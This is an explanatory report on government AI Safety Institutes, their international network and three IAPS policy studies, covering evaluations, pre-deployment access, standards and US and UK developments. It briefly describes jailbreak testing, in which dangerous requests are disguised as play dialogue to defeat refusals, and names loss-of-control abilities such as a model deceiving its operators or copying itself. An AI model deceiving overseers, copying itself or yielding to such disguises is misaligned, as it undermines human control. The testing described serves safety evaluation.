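# The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy on AI Safety Institutes and their international network

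## AI Safety Institutes, their network and the IAPS studies

An AI Safety Institute is a government body with technical staff who test advanced AI systems and study how to make them safe. The UK and the US announced the first two in November 2023. Japan followed in February 2024, and by October 2024 the EU, Singapore, France and Canada had created or announced bodies with at least some of the same tasks. In May 2024 ten countries and the EU declared that they wanted to link such bodies in an international network. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (the Network) held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024.

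In late 2024 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, published three studies of these developments. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) described the institutes of the UK, the US and Japan. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) proposed how the Network should work. For *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* (2024), Elmgren and Guest searched for organisations in China doing the same kind of work as the institutes.

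### Why governments wanted their own testers

In 2023 the companies that built the most capable AI systems also ran most of the safety tests on them. The UK government wrote in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) that only a small number of private organisations were testing such systems. Nobody outside the companies could verify the results, and developers had no common quality standard for the tests. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), the British team that later became the UK institute, warned in its first progress report that AI companies would be "marking their own homework" without a neutral third party.

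Another reason was that much of the knowledge needed for some tests is secret. To find out whether a chatbot gives real help to someone making a chemical weapon, for example, a tester has to know what real help would look like. The UK government argued that only governments could run such tests. The taskforce's advisory board therefore included the director of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, and a deputy national security adviser, alongside AI researchers such as Yoshua Bengio.

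Governments also lacked people who understood the technology. When Ian Hogarth became chair of the taskforce in June 2023, only one of the roughly 1,500 civil servants at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology was a researcher in frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems of the moment. He had interrupted his PhD to take the job. A ministry with so little expertise has to take a company's technical claims on trust when it decides whether to write rules. By May 2024 the UK institute had more than 30 technical researchers.

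Governments gave this reason for creating new bodies, but state testers still depend on companies for access to the systems they test. Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI had promised the taskforce deep access to their models. However, the UK government set up its institute to exchange information with companies on a voluntary basis, so the check on the companies depended partly on their willingness to cooperate.

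### Evaluations, early access and standards

A safety evaluation tests what an AI system can or will do in a risky area, such as cyberattack or biological misuse. Some evaluations test safeguards, such as a chatbot's training to refuse dangerous requests. A tester sends the chatbot a batch of such requests and counts the refusals, then sends the same requests in disguise, perhaps as dialogue for a play, and counts again. A large drop in refusals means the safeguard is weak. Testers call a disguise that works a jailbreak. The UK AI Safety Institute tested several publicly available models in April 2024 and found that even basic jailbreaks defeated their safeguards, according to its *Fourth progress report* (2024).

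Other evaluations measure ability, for example by setting the model a hacking exercise or asking it questions that normally require expert training in chemistry. The UK government's founding paper also listed harms to society, such as manipulation and biased output, and abilities that could lead to a loss of human control, such as a model deceiving its operators or copying itself.

A reassuring test result is weaker evidence than an alarming one. Completing a dangerous task proves that a model can do it, but when a model fails, the testers may not have found the instructions that bring the ability out. The UK government acknowledged this from the start, saying its institute would not declare any system "safe" or take responsibility for release decisions. A year later, Adan and colleagues still saw large gaps. Existing methods could not establish whether a system might act autonomously in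 unexpected ways, and researchers were unsure how far test results carried over to the real world.

Pre-deployment access means that a company lets an outside body test a model before its public release, when the company can still strengthen a safeguard or hold the model back. Araujo and colleagues recount, for example, that Anthropic worked with the UK institute in 2024 on a safety evaluation of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, and that the US institute also received the results.

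It was hard for outsiders to judge how well such access worked in general. Araujo and colleagues cite press reports from April 2024 that companies were failing to cooperate with the UK institute, but the institute denied this. In its progress report a month later, the institute reported "real engagement" from leading companies and confirmed that it had tested one frontier model before deployment, but did not name the model.

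A technical standard is an agreed set of rules or guidelines for doing something the same way each time. AI testing needs standards because results depend on method. In the Network's first joint exercise, experts from the US, the UK and Singapore tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on general academic knowledge, performance in several languages and "closed-domain" hallucinations, in which a model makes things up. The U.S. Department of Commerce reported afterwards that small differences in method could affect the results. Two institutes could therefore test the same system and reach different conclusions. A standard might specify which questions testers ask, how many attempts they allow the model and how they score the answers.

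Specialised bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization normally write standards, and they are often slow because they consult widely. Araujo and colleagues distinguish developing a standard (working out common methods and guidelines) from setting one (turning those guidelines into official and often enforceable rules).

### From a British taskforce to an international network

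The first institute grew out of the UK's Foundation Model Taskforce, which had a rather different job. The government announced £100 million for the taskforce on 24 April 2023. Foundation models are AI systems trained on huge volumes of data and usable for many tasks; the best known are those behind ChatGPT. The announcement, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, focused mostly on economic growth, better public services and "sovereign" national capability. Ministers modelled the taskforce on the one that had procured Covid-19 vaccines, and they planned to spend the money on computing infrastructure and public procurement. They treated safety mainly as a way to earn the public trust that wide adoption would require.

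By the autumn the priorities had changed. On 7 September 2023 the government renamed the team the Frontier AI Taskforce, citing the risks of frontier systems. Its progress report of that day defined the mission as building a research team inside government that could evaluate those risks, and the description hardly mentioned adoption any more. Araujo and colleagues omit this change. They present the April taskforce as an effort to concentrate government work on the most advanced models, which makes the institute's origins look more focused on safety than they were.

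The second renaming came within two months. Michelle Donelan, then the technology secretary, told a House of Lords committee in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (2023) that Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had announced an AI Safety Institute on 26 October. The taskforce became the institute on 2 November, at the close of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* (2023) stated that the institute would test frontier models before and after release and that Hogarth would remain chair.

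The summit was the first of its kind. Twenty-eight countries, including the US and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, which described frontier models as a particular source of risk, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology. The participants also agreed to a scientific report on the capabilities and risks of advanced AI, with Bengio as chair. A smaller group of eleven countries and the leading AI companies agreed to work together on safety evaluations.

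The US announced its own institute the same week, while Vice President Kamala Harris and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo were in Britain for the summit. The U.S. Department of Commerce (2023), in *At the Direction of President Biden*, placed the institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency with a long history of developing technical standards. NIST suited the mandate because the department wanted the institute to work on standards for safety, security and testing, and on ways of authenticating AI-generated content, as much as on evaluating the most advanced models.

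Japan launched its institute on 14 February 2024 within the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body linked to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI). METI's announcement, *Launch of AI Safety Institute* (2024), listed modest, provisional tasks: examining criteria, standards and methods for safety evaluation, and working with the British and American institutes.

The idea of a formal network came out of the next summit, in Seoul. On 21 May 2024, leaders representing Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US endorsed the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). They expressed a "shared ambition to develop an international network" and listed steps that this "may include", such as sharing information about models, monitoring harms and creating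 evaluations together. Araujo and colleagues date the Network's establishment to Seoul, but the statement sets no budget, membership list or timetable.

Those questions were left for the Network's first meeting, which the US Departments of Commerce and State hosted in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024. The Network began with ten members: Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Australia from Asia and the Pacific; the UK, France and the EU (as a bloc) from Europe; the US and Canada from North America; and Kenya from Africa.

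Kenya was new since Seoul, while Germany and Italy now took part only through the EU. The US institute became the first chair. The organisers planned a working meeting of technical experts on the risks of synthetic content (AI-generated text, images, audio and video), the testing of foundation models, and risk assessment for advanced systems. Companies, academics and civil society groups attended, as did scientists from governments outside the Network.

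The members arrived with a joint mission statement and the results of their joint Llama exercise. Governments and philanthropies had also pledged more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, by far the largest sum on the agenda. That money went to already widespread problems such as fraud, impersonation and sexual imagery, and the Llama exercise had not covered weapons or cyberattacks. The Network's first projects therefore did not focus on the extreme risks that had dominated discussion at Bletchley.

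### IAPS and its three studies

The think tank Rethink Priorities announced IAPS in *Introducing the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* as a new organisation whose mission is to reduce risks from frontier AI. Rethink Priorities remains its fiscal sponsor, and IAPS answers to Rethink Priorities' board. IAPS describes itself as nonpartisan. Philanthropic bodies and individual donors fund its work, and it takes no money from for-profit organisations.

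The first-wave report, published in October 2024, examined what the British, American and Japanese institutes had in common, what they did, and what their critics objected to. Araujo and colleagues based this descriptive brief on public documents, mainly government web pages and strategy papers, with some company announcements and press articles. They called it "a simplified snapshot rather than a timeless prescription". Only the UK institute had published substantial work on evaluations, so the report often describes what the US and Japanese institutes intended to do. Most of its comparison of budgets and activities across seven jurisdictions comes from one think-tank article published in September 2024.

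Adan and colleagues wrote their paper for the San Francisco meeting and published it shortly beforehand. They asked which work the Network should prioritize, what structure it should have, and how it could best promote cooperation. The paper is a commentary whose proposals draw on what governments had agreed in Seoul and on the design of older international bodies, such as the Financial Action Task Force, which coordinates action against money laundering. Such analogies can show that an arrangement is workable somewhere, but they are weaker evidence that it would suit a group of technical institutes with very unequal resources and no secretariat.

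China had no official institute at the time, so Elmgren and Guest asked which government-linked Chinese institutions did work similar to that of the UK and US institutes, and which would make the most promising partners for foreign institutes. They systematically reviewed open sources and recommended five institutions. Such a review captures what Chinese organisations publish, including their test suites, draft standards and conference programmes. It is a poorer guide to how much influence an organisation has inside the Chinese state, and Elmgren and Guest sometimes had to qualify their claims about influence with "likely".

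Guest is an author of all three studies and Araujo of two, and the studies build on one another. Adan and colleagues take the idea of a first wave from the October report and their candidates for Chinese participation from the China study. Agreement among the three therefore reflects one team's view and is not independent support. The studies also use old names for the UK and US institutes and the Network, which have all since been renamed.

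## What makes a body a first-wave institute

Araujo and colleagues used "first wave" to mean the British, American and Japanese institutes. They expected others to use their list of what the three had in common, though they did not write it as an entry test. They thought a government planning an institute might be confused by the different models, and the Network would need some basis for deciding who could join.

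### Three traits and three exclusions

First-wave institutes are safety-focused, governmental and technical. "Safety" has the Bletchley Declaration's meaning, which covers both deliberate misuse and a failure of human control. Araujo and colleagues thought these risks needed a dedicated body because the leading models change quickly. They would leave AI's effects on particular sectors, such as health care, to the agencies already responsible for those sectors.

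Being part of government gives an institute money and legitimacy, and other agencies may share sensitive information with it. Araujo and colleagues also thought a public body was less likely than an industry-led one to serve special interests. They did not treat the Chinese AI Safety Network, a group of Chinese research organisations, as an institute, partly because it lacked government involvement.

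The third trait means that the core staff are technical specialists more than career officials. The US institute hired Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training models on human feedback. The UK institute hired Geoffrey Irving, known for his work on "debate", in which AI systems argue against each other so that a person can judge their answers. The Japanese institute fits the trait only loosely, since it had announced that it would not do its own research and development.

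First-wave institutes do not run all of a country's AI policy, because the field is too large for one specialist body and will keep growing. They are also not complex bureaucracies. A small expert staff can keep up with a fast-moving technology, whereas an agency that allocates budgets or welfare payments needs slower procedures to treat people fairly.

Finally, the institutes have no regulatory powers, so they cannot force a company to hand over a model or stop it from releasing one. Araujo and colleagues argued that such powers would bring extra bureaucracy and draw an institute into political disputes over a valuable industry.

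The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy was inconsistent about whether a first-wave institute can have regulatory powers. Its summary lists the absence of such powers among the institutes' fundamental characteristics, but its main text calls them only "relatively incompatible" with the model and says that institutes have "typically" not had them "so far". An institute that gained a legal right to test models would no longer belong to the first wave on the stricter reading, but would just be an unusual member on the looser one.

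### Seven jurisdictions in 2024

Araujo and colleagues compared the first wave with similar bodies in four other jurisdictions. The funding figures below, which they reported in October 2024, are no longer current.

| Jurisdiction and body | Main activities | Funding reported in 2024 | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK: AI Safety Institute | Evaluations, research, international coordination | £100 million until 2030 | First wave |
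| US: AI Safety Institute | Evaluations, developing and setting standards | $10 million for 2024/2025 | First wave |
| Japan: AI Safety Institute | Evaluations, developing standards | Unclear | First wave |
| EU: AI Office | Codes of practice, regulation, evaluations | €46.5 million for setup | Same period, but distinct |
| Singapore: Digital Trust Centre | Research | $37 million for setup in 2022; later funding unclear | Possibly similar to the first wave |
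| Canada: AI Safety Institute | Evaluations | C$50 million | Possibly similar to the first wave |
| France: AI Evaluation Center | Research and innovation, evaluations | Unclear | Possibly a new trend |

The sums are hard to compare because some cover setup and others cover running costs over very different periods. The British figure is an especially doubtful guide to annual spending. It comes to less than £20 million a year if spread over the years to 2030. But in November 2026 the Associated Press reported that the American body's $10 million a year was about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, which implies roughly $80 million a year for the UK (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Either British spending rose steeply or the 2024 table spread the money over too long a period.

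The EU AI Office has all three traits. It is a public body with a unit for AI safety, it evaluates general-purpose models, and it represents the EU in the Network. Araujo and colleagues still placed it outside the first wave because it regulates the whole EU market for AI, which gives it both the broad responsibilities and the legal powers that the exclusions rule out.

Singapore and Canada were hard to classify because too little information was available. Singapore had refocused an existing research centre on safety and evaluations, but Araujo and colleagues could not tell whether it now worked like the first-wave institutes. Canada had announced an institute but published nothing about its progress.

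France's centre also worked mainly on evaluations, much like the first-wave institutes, but Araujo and colleagues set it apart because of wider French policy. France put innovation ahead of safety, and it had renamed the next AI Safety Summit, which it was to host in February 2025, the AI Action Summit. They suggested that a "second wave" of institutes might follow, with more interest in the benefits of AI. Such institutes could appeal to developing countries and to India, where the debate centred on health, education and agriculture. They were guessing where French policy would lead, and they acknowledged that they had too little information to analyse a second wave.

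### Criticism of the safety focus

One criticism of the focus on safety was that evaluations cannot establish that a model is safe. Matt Davies, Andrew Strait and Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, made this argument in *Safety First?* (2024). As Araujo and colleagues summarise it, developers can game benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) and red-teaming exercises, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Such tests also tend to miss bias and unfairness, and testing a model on its own shows little about its effects in use. For example, a chatbot might answer medical questions well in a laboratory and still cause harm in a clinic where overworked staff stop checking its answers.

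Other critics complained that safety work holds back innovation. Araujo and colleagues found this view mainly among American interest groups, which feared that restrictions would help China in the AI competition. They also cited European worries about the EU AI Act. Those worries are weak evidence against the first-wave model because the Act is a law that imposes binding duties, which the first-wave institutes could not do.

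In reply, Araujo and colleagues suggested that institutes publish their priorities, explaining why they had chosen some problems first and which they would take up later. They cited a plan in which NIST ranked topics for work on AI standards and briefly gave its criteria. Publishing priorities is a reasonable answer to the complaint that institutes neglect bias or competitiveness, since it lets critics argue with the ranking. It does little about the Ada Lovelace Institute's criticism of the method, because explaining the choice of test does not make the result more reliable if a developer can game it.

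### Access without powers

Because the institutes lack powers, access is voluntary, and a company that dislikes an institute's findings can refuse next time. This creates a different risk, regulatory capture, in which a public body comes to serve the industry it is meant to oversee. Araujo and colleagues report two versions of the concern. Officials might become too lenient with companies they rely on, particularly when the companies themselves proposed the commitments that officials oversee. Voluntary testing could also make governments less inclined to pass effective rules, because it gives the impression that somebody is already dealing with the problem.

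The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy argued that safety institutes should be transparent and leave regulation to other agencies. A company would then have less reason to treat a safety institute's staff as opponents, and the safety institute could advise regulators on what it had learned. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy also conceded that putting technical experts and regulators in one agency has benefits. The rules might be technically sounder and better suited to the industry, and outside experts might find it easier to contribute.

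An institute that leaves regulation to others can pass its findings to a regulator only where one exists. In the UK, nobody had begun regulating frontier models by late 2026. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, found that the country had no legislative framework for the safety of frontier AI.

Araujo and colleagues' explanation of access also contains a tension. They argue that institutes do better without powers of their own, but also that being part of government probably helped the institutes negotiate access, because companies that refused risked stronger enforcement. The two claims are compatible as long as companies believe that the government might legislate. If a government promises never to do so, its institute loses part of its bargaining position, however good its relations with companies are.

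Araujo and colleagues do not show that this fear changed any company's behaviour. Companies may have other motives, such as learning what officials with access to secret information know about threats, or being able to tell customers that a government has tested their product. The British and American experience since 2024 gives some indication of how much institutes can rely on companies' goodwill.

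### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, but the institute's work has stayed fairly broad. Its website describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI. Its researchers have compared the hacking abilities of open and closed models and published a study in *Science* of how chatbots persuade people. The institute has more than 100 technical staff, up from just over 30 in May 2024. It is now much larger than the body that Araujo and colleagues described, but it still has the three traits.

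The institute has also kept its access to models. In October 2026 the government announced that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, after work with leading developers and the US government (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute's pre-deployment evaluations with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities. This record is better than press reports in April 2024 suggested, and the institute achieved it without the power to compel companies.

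Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn, however, that the institute's access has been under threat because it depends on the companies' goodwill. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models before release. It also does not oblige companies to disclose incidents, or to act when the institute considers a model more dangerous than they do. The ten gaps the committee identified in British AI safety policy include the lack of legal powers to access models and to restrict or halt their deployment.

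In the October announcement, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, urged companies not to release systems whose risks they could not adequately control. The government also said it would explore stronger protections through its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Later that month, Smith (2026) reported in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the government had tabled a new clause for the bill, which would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms.

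If Parliament passes the clause, its effect on the institute will depend on who uses the powers. A separate regulator could order a test and ask the institute to run it. That would be close to the division of labour that Araujo and colleagues recommended, and the institute would still meet their definition. If the institute itself could order inspections, it would begin to resemble the EU AI Office. It would no longer rely on companies' goodwill for access, but companies might volunteer less information.

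### CAISI and the proposal for a larger centre

The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, replacing "safety" with "innovation" in its name. Araujo and colleagues had expected innovation-centred institutes to come from France and perhaps from developing countries, but the US, a founding member of the first wave, was among those that adopted the language.

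CAISI continued testing after the change of name. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a 2025 memo, describes CAISI's evaluations as consistently rigorous and proposes a much larger centre, "CAISI+". An unnamed fellow on a part-time policy programme wrote the memo, and the Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation, published it. IAPS posted a link with a summary of the recommendations, which shows that it thought the idea worth circulating, but the memo is weaker evidence of the think tank's own position than the 2024 studies are.

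The proposed centre would cost $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run, roughly seven to fifteen times CAISI's budget. It would have 80 to 150 technical staff. Part of the setup money would pay for a computing facility secure enough to withstand attacks by foreign states. Some evaluations require a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and anyone who steals the weights can run the model. Its computing cluster could be fairly small, since the author cites an estimate that 128 to 512 advanced chips would be enough.

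The director of CAISI+ would also become the principal adviser on AI risks to the president and the National Security Council, with the right to convene emergency meetings of senior officials and contribute to the president's daily intelligence briefing. The proposal was more cautious about legal powers. The White House would study whether the centre needed a right of access to models or the power to issue subpoenas (legal orders to hand over information), and report to Congress.

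CAISI+ would fit the first-wave model in size, since the UK institute already has a similarly large technical staff. Its focus on large-scale risks is, if anything, narrower than that of the 2024 institutes. Its emergency role fits less well, because Araujo and colleagues valued institutes that stayed out of ordinary government business, and a director who convenes security officials in a crisis would be closely involved in it. If Congress later granted CAISI+ access and subpoena powers, it would also lose the trait that was supposed to keep companies cooperative.

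### The White House takes a larger part

The expansion had not happened by November 2026. The centre still received $10 million a year and had trouble keeping a director. According to ABC News, the government hired one in April 2026 and fired him within days. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported in July that his successor, Chris Fall, had resigned after three months. The head of NIST, Arvind Raman, then became acting director.

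CAISI still gained access to more models in May 2026, when Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let it review them before release, according to techyes' *Trump ai executive order* (2026). The companies agreed under an administration openly hostile to heavy regulation, which suggests that fear of new laws was not their only motive.

A month later President Donald Trump gave other agencies the leading role in early access to models. His Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), instructed officials to design a voluntary framework for testing the most capable models. Developers could give the government access for up to 30 days before they released a model to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, would use classified tests of models'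 cyber abilities to decide which ones the framework covered.

The order does not mention CAISI. The Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA were to lead the work and consult the Commerce Department through NIST, CAISI's parent body. Araujo and colleagues had thought institutes would benefit from other agencies' secrets, but under the order an intelligence agency runs the secret tests itself. CAISI still kept a role in the framework, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

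The order also states that its section on frontier models does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit for releasing an AI model. Congress could still require one by law, but companies had little reason to expect that from this administration.

How voluntary the system is in practice is disputed. Officials completed the framework in August but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called it a "de facto" licensing system and found it still unpublished in mid-October. If he is right, companies are responding to government pressure without a legal duty, much as Araujo and colleagues supposed. He also asked whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the UK institute would have a serious problem, because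 American companies make many of the models it needs to test.

By October the centre had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). On 29 September, Trump had ordered federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "AI" (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). Reuters, citing the news site The Information, reported on 12 October that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

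In November former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the administration might alter or play down findings that the industry disliked, while others expected the centre to gain influence and perhaps money. The critics' concern was hard to dismiss because the centre had already stopped publishing its evaluations. In August members of Congress began asking why it had stopped.

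The American centre is still small and still has no regulatory powers, as the 2024 definition requires. Araujo and colleagues expected a body like this to be nimble and relatively free of political friction. Instead, the centre's small budget and lack of a settled legal basis have left it exposed to changes of leadership and control. CAISI+ proposed giving the centre direct access to the president, but with a large budget and a role fixed in law.

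Congress has considered part of that proposal. On 25 June 2026 the House science committee advanced a bill by Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, that would put the centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A president would find it harder to rename or move a centre established by statute.

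## What the institutes do: research, standards and cooperation

Araujo and colleagues divide the work of the first-wave institutes into three functions. Research builds knowledge about how advanced AI systems behave and how to make them safer. Work on standards turns that knowledge into guidelines for companies and other governments. Cooperation brings governments, companies and scientists together. Safety evaluations are central to the model because one evaluation can serve all three functions.

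To research whether a chatbot helps beginners break into computer networks, an institute might design hacking exercises, run the model through them and publish the method so that others can repeat it. If other testers adopt the exercises and the scoring rules, the test becomes the basis of a standard. It also makes cooperation easier, because an official in Tokyo can understand a result from London. Araujo and colleagues call evaluations a "shared language" for this reason.

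They also want evaluations to guide decisions, so that passing or failing a test leads to an action agreed beforehand. An institute without regulatory powers cannot enforce that action, so the agreement has to come from elsewhere, such as a company's own safety policy or a regulator's rules.

Governments were still working out the shared language in 2025, when members of the Network met in San Diego to seek consensus on good evaluation practice. According to the UK AI Security Institute, they agreed, among other things, that an evaluation needs a clear objective. Agreeing on how to score a particular test is considerably harder.

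### The record in the UK, the US and Japan

By October 2024 only the UK institute had published substantial evaluations. Besides the jailbreak tests, its May 2024 results covered models' ability to help with cyberattacks, their expert knowledge of chemistry and biology, and their ability to carry out a series of actions without human direction. It had also made Inspect, its software for building and running tests, available to anyone.

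Besides testing, the British institute was studying safety cases, which are structured arguments that an AI system is safe in a particular setting. A safety case could make up for a weakness of evaluations, because whoever writes it would have to explain why a failure to find dangerous behaviour is good evidence that there is none. The institute also helped the field grow by offering grants to outside researchers.

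The US institute mostly had plans. It intended to test models before release and develop technical safeguards, and in August 2024 it signed agreements on research and testing with Anthropic and OpenAI. Its main publication was a draft guide for developers on preventing misuse, which advised on identifying threats, setting risk thresholds and protecting models from theft. Araujo and colleagues count this draft as research but admit that it resembles standards work, so they had little evidence of American research distinct from standards. The institute's successor, CAISI, published evaluations for a time.

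Araujo and colleagues describe Japan's institute as "downstream" because it would do no research and development of its own and would instead use tests from partners such as the UK and the US. They thought the EU and Canada might do the same, because both had less money, talent and access to leading companies. But if research is a core function of a first-wave institute, Japan's institute performed only two of the three core functions. The model describes how the three countries divided the work better than it describes each institute.

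The evidence for cooperation was more consistent. All three institutes listed it among their aims, and governments had signed many bilateral agreements. The UK institute also managed the international scientific report on advanced AI that governments had agreed to at Bletchley. The full report appeared in January 2025, with Chinese scientists among its advisers. Araujo and colleagues thought later editions might combine the Network's expertise with a more representative body such as the UN.

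### Developing standards and setting them

The UK institute developed standards by building tests and sharing its software, but it left official standards to the AI Standards Hub, a separate body led by the Alan Turing Institute. This suited a research organisation, but it meant that others had to turn British methods into rules.

NIST, the agency that houses the US institute, had more experience getting others to adopt its guidelines. It published a framework for managing AI risks in 2023, and Japan aligned its own AI guidelines for business with it. Araujo and colleagues are inconsistent about whether the US institute was setting standards. Their overview of the institutes lists "developing and setting standards" among its activities, but they later write that NIST and the institute were only beginning the process and not yet setting any.

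The EU AI Office went furthest towards setting standards. The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document their models, among other duties, and some must also evaluate them, report serious incidents and protect them from cyberattack. In 2024 the EU was preparing codes of practice that would describe how to meet these duties. The codes would be voluntary, but a company that ignored one would have to prove its compliance by a more burdensome route, which would give companies a strong reason to follow them. The codes would also fill the gap until formal European standards, which take longer to write, were ready.

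The first-wave institutes' work on standards consisted mostly of drafts, shared methods and advice. The clearest case of standard-setting came from a body outside the first wave.

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024) considers how the institutes could do more on standards. Fort also co-wrote the first-wave report, so the two works are not independent. The main international forum for AI standards is SC 42, a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission. By August 2024 it had published 31 AI standards and was working on 35 more.

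Fort thought the committee was too slow for frontier AI. It works on topics that its members propose and approve, and it normally revises a standard every five years. Its members are mostly general standards bodies that know little about advanced AI and rely on consulting interested parties in their own countries, which could let industry dominate. Most of the finished standards are also behind a paywall.

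Fort compared three routes to an international standard. The ratings are informed judgements, since few institutes had yet tried to write one.

| Route | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institutes of the countries that agreed the Seoul Declaration | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The US and China, perhaps with the Seoul countries | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
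| SC 42, with institutes as advisers | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpreting how models work |

Governments could combine the routes by having a few like-minded institutes draft a standard quickly, try it out and then submit it to SC 42 for wider approval. Within ISO, the institutes could only advise, because each country has a single representative, usually its national standards body.

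Fort acknowledged that most institutes, above all the British one, would need a broader mandate and more staff to write standards together. This is hard to reconcile with the first-wave report, which praises the institutes for being small and specialised. An institute that negotiates international standards needs diplomats and procedures as well as researchers, and taking on the work of the bodies it was meant to speed up would make it slower.

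### Do the institutes duplicate other bodies?

Standards organisations already have procedures and members around the world. The UN includes developing countries, while only rich governments had set up institutes by October 2024. China also preferred to discuss AI through the UN. Araujo and colleagues feared that adding institutes alongside these bodies could create bureaucracy and blur responsibility. They also saw a risk that the institutes would duplicate one another's work. If each new institute runs the same general evaluations, each adds less than the one before.

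The institutes can speed up standard-setting, which would otherwise take years, by providing money and technical experts. Fort's account of SC 42 supports this. But a quickly written standard is useful only if other countries adopt it, and Fort rated the fastest route lowest on legitimacy. Araujo and colleagues suggest pairing the institutes with established international organisations, though they concede that this could slow the institutes down.

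The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy also argues that some overlap is useful because it adds another line of defence. This is convincing for evaluations, since a second team may find a dangerous ability that the first missed. The argument is weaker for standards, because two competing standards for the same test defeat the purpose of having one.

Specialisation would reduce overlap between the institutes. Araujo and colleagues suggest that countries important to the chip industry, such as Japan and the Netherlands, could work on compute governance, which means overseeing AI through the computing power it needs. The UK and Canada could focus on research, and the EU and Brazil on rules for industry. Smaller countries might share a regional institute.

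But they also ask how information about models would pass between an institute that only does research and one housed within a regulator. For example, the UK institute might test a model that a company supplied voluntarily and find that it gives real help with chemical weapons. If the institute tells the EU AI Office, the company could face a European investigation and might refuse the next British test. If the institute keeps the result to itself, the AI Office has to duplicate the work.

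The institute could instead share the test but not the result. The AI Office would then run the test under its own legal powers, without having to design it. Araujo and colleagues do not resolve this question, though they recognise that companies want fewer duplicate requests and protection for their trade secrets. Specialisation is easier to justify for research and test design than for findings about a particular company's model.

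### Which tests governments should build

Institutes can also avoid duplication by leaving some evaluations to others. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes four ways to develop an evaluation: a government institute can build it alone, build it with contractors, pay an outside group to build it independently, or leave it to an AI company. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published the paper, and IAPS lists three of its staff, Araujo, Guest and Joe O'Brien, as co-authors.

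Companies that test their own models know them best but have an interest in favourable results. Outside testers may face similar pressure if they depend on the same companies for business. An institute is more independent and can use secret information, but building every test itself would be expensive and would do little to help other testers develop.

Thurnherr and colleagues recommend first identifying who could build a given test, based on expertise, money, security clearance and access to the model. They would then choose among the capable candidates based on how quickly each could work and how independent it is. A company with a conflict of interest may still be acceptable if a public body could tell when the company's test does not work.

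A test of whether a model gives detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons may require classified knowledge and deep access to the model, so Thurnherr and colleagues assign it to government institutes. A test of whether a model helps people use unclassified information for the same purpose needs biologists but probably no security clearance. For this second test, Thurnherr and colleagues suggest funding several outside groups and perhaps also requiring companies to develop tests that the government can verify.

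This gives government institutes a narrower role than the three-function model does, but one that is easier to defend against the charge that they are redundant. The paper also applies the idea between countries, so that institutes in countries with leading AI companies could build the tests that need deep access and run them for others. That would save money, but it would leave most governments relying on a few institutes for their most important results. Thurnherr and colleagues warned that budget cuts could turn the institutes into a "single point of failure", which was one reason they wanted a market with many independent testers. They argue from criteria and worked examples, and have no data yet on which kind of developer produces better tests.

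### Searching for the functions in China

Elmgren and Guest used the three functions as a guide when they searched English-language reports, Chinese search engines and Chinese government documents for Chinese counterparts. An organisation qualified if it performed at least one function and had close links to the government. The bar for performing a function was fairly low, since two relevant publications or projects were enough, even for an organisation that mainly did other things.

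The search was harder because the Chinese word *ānquán* means both "safety" and "security", and the Communist Party has often used it to refer to national security and state control over AI. Elmgren and Guest therefore looked at what each organisation tested or wrote about.

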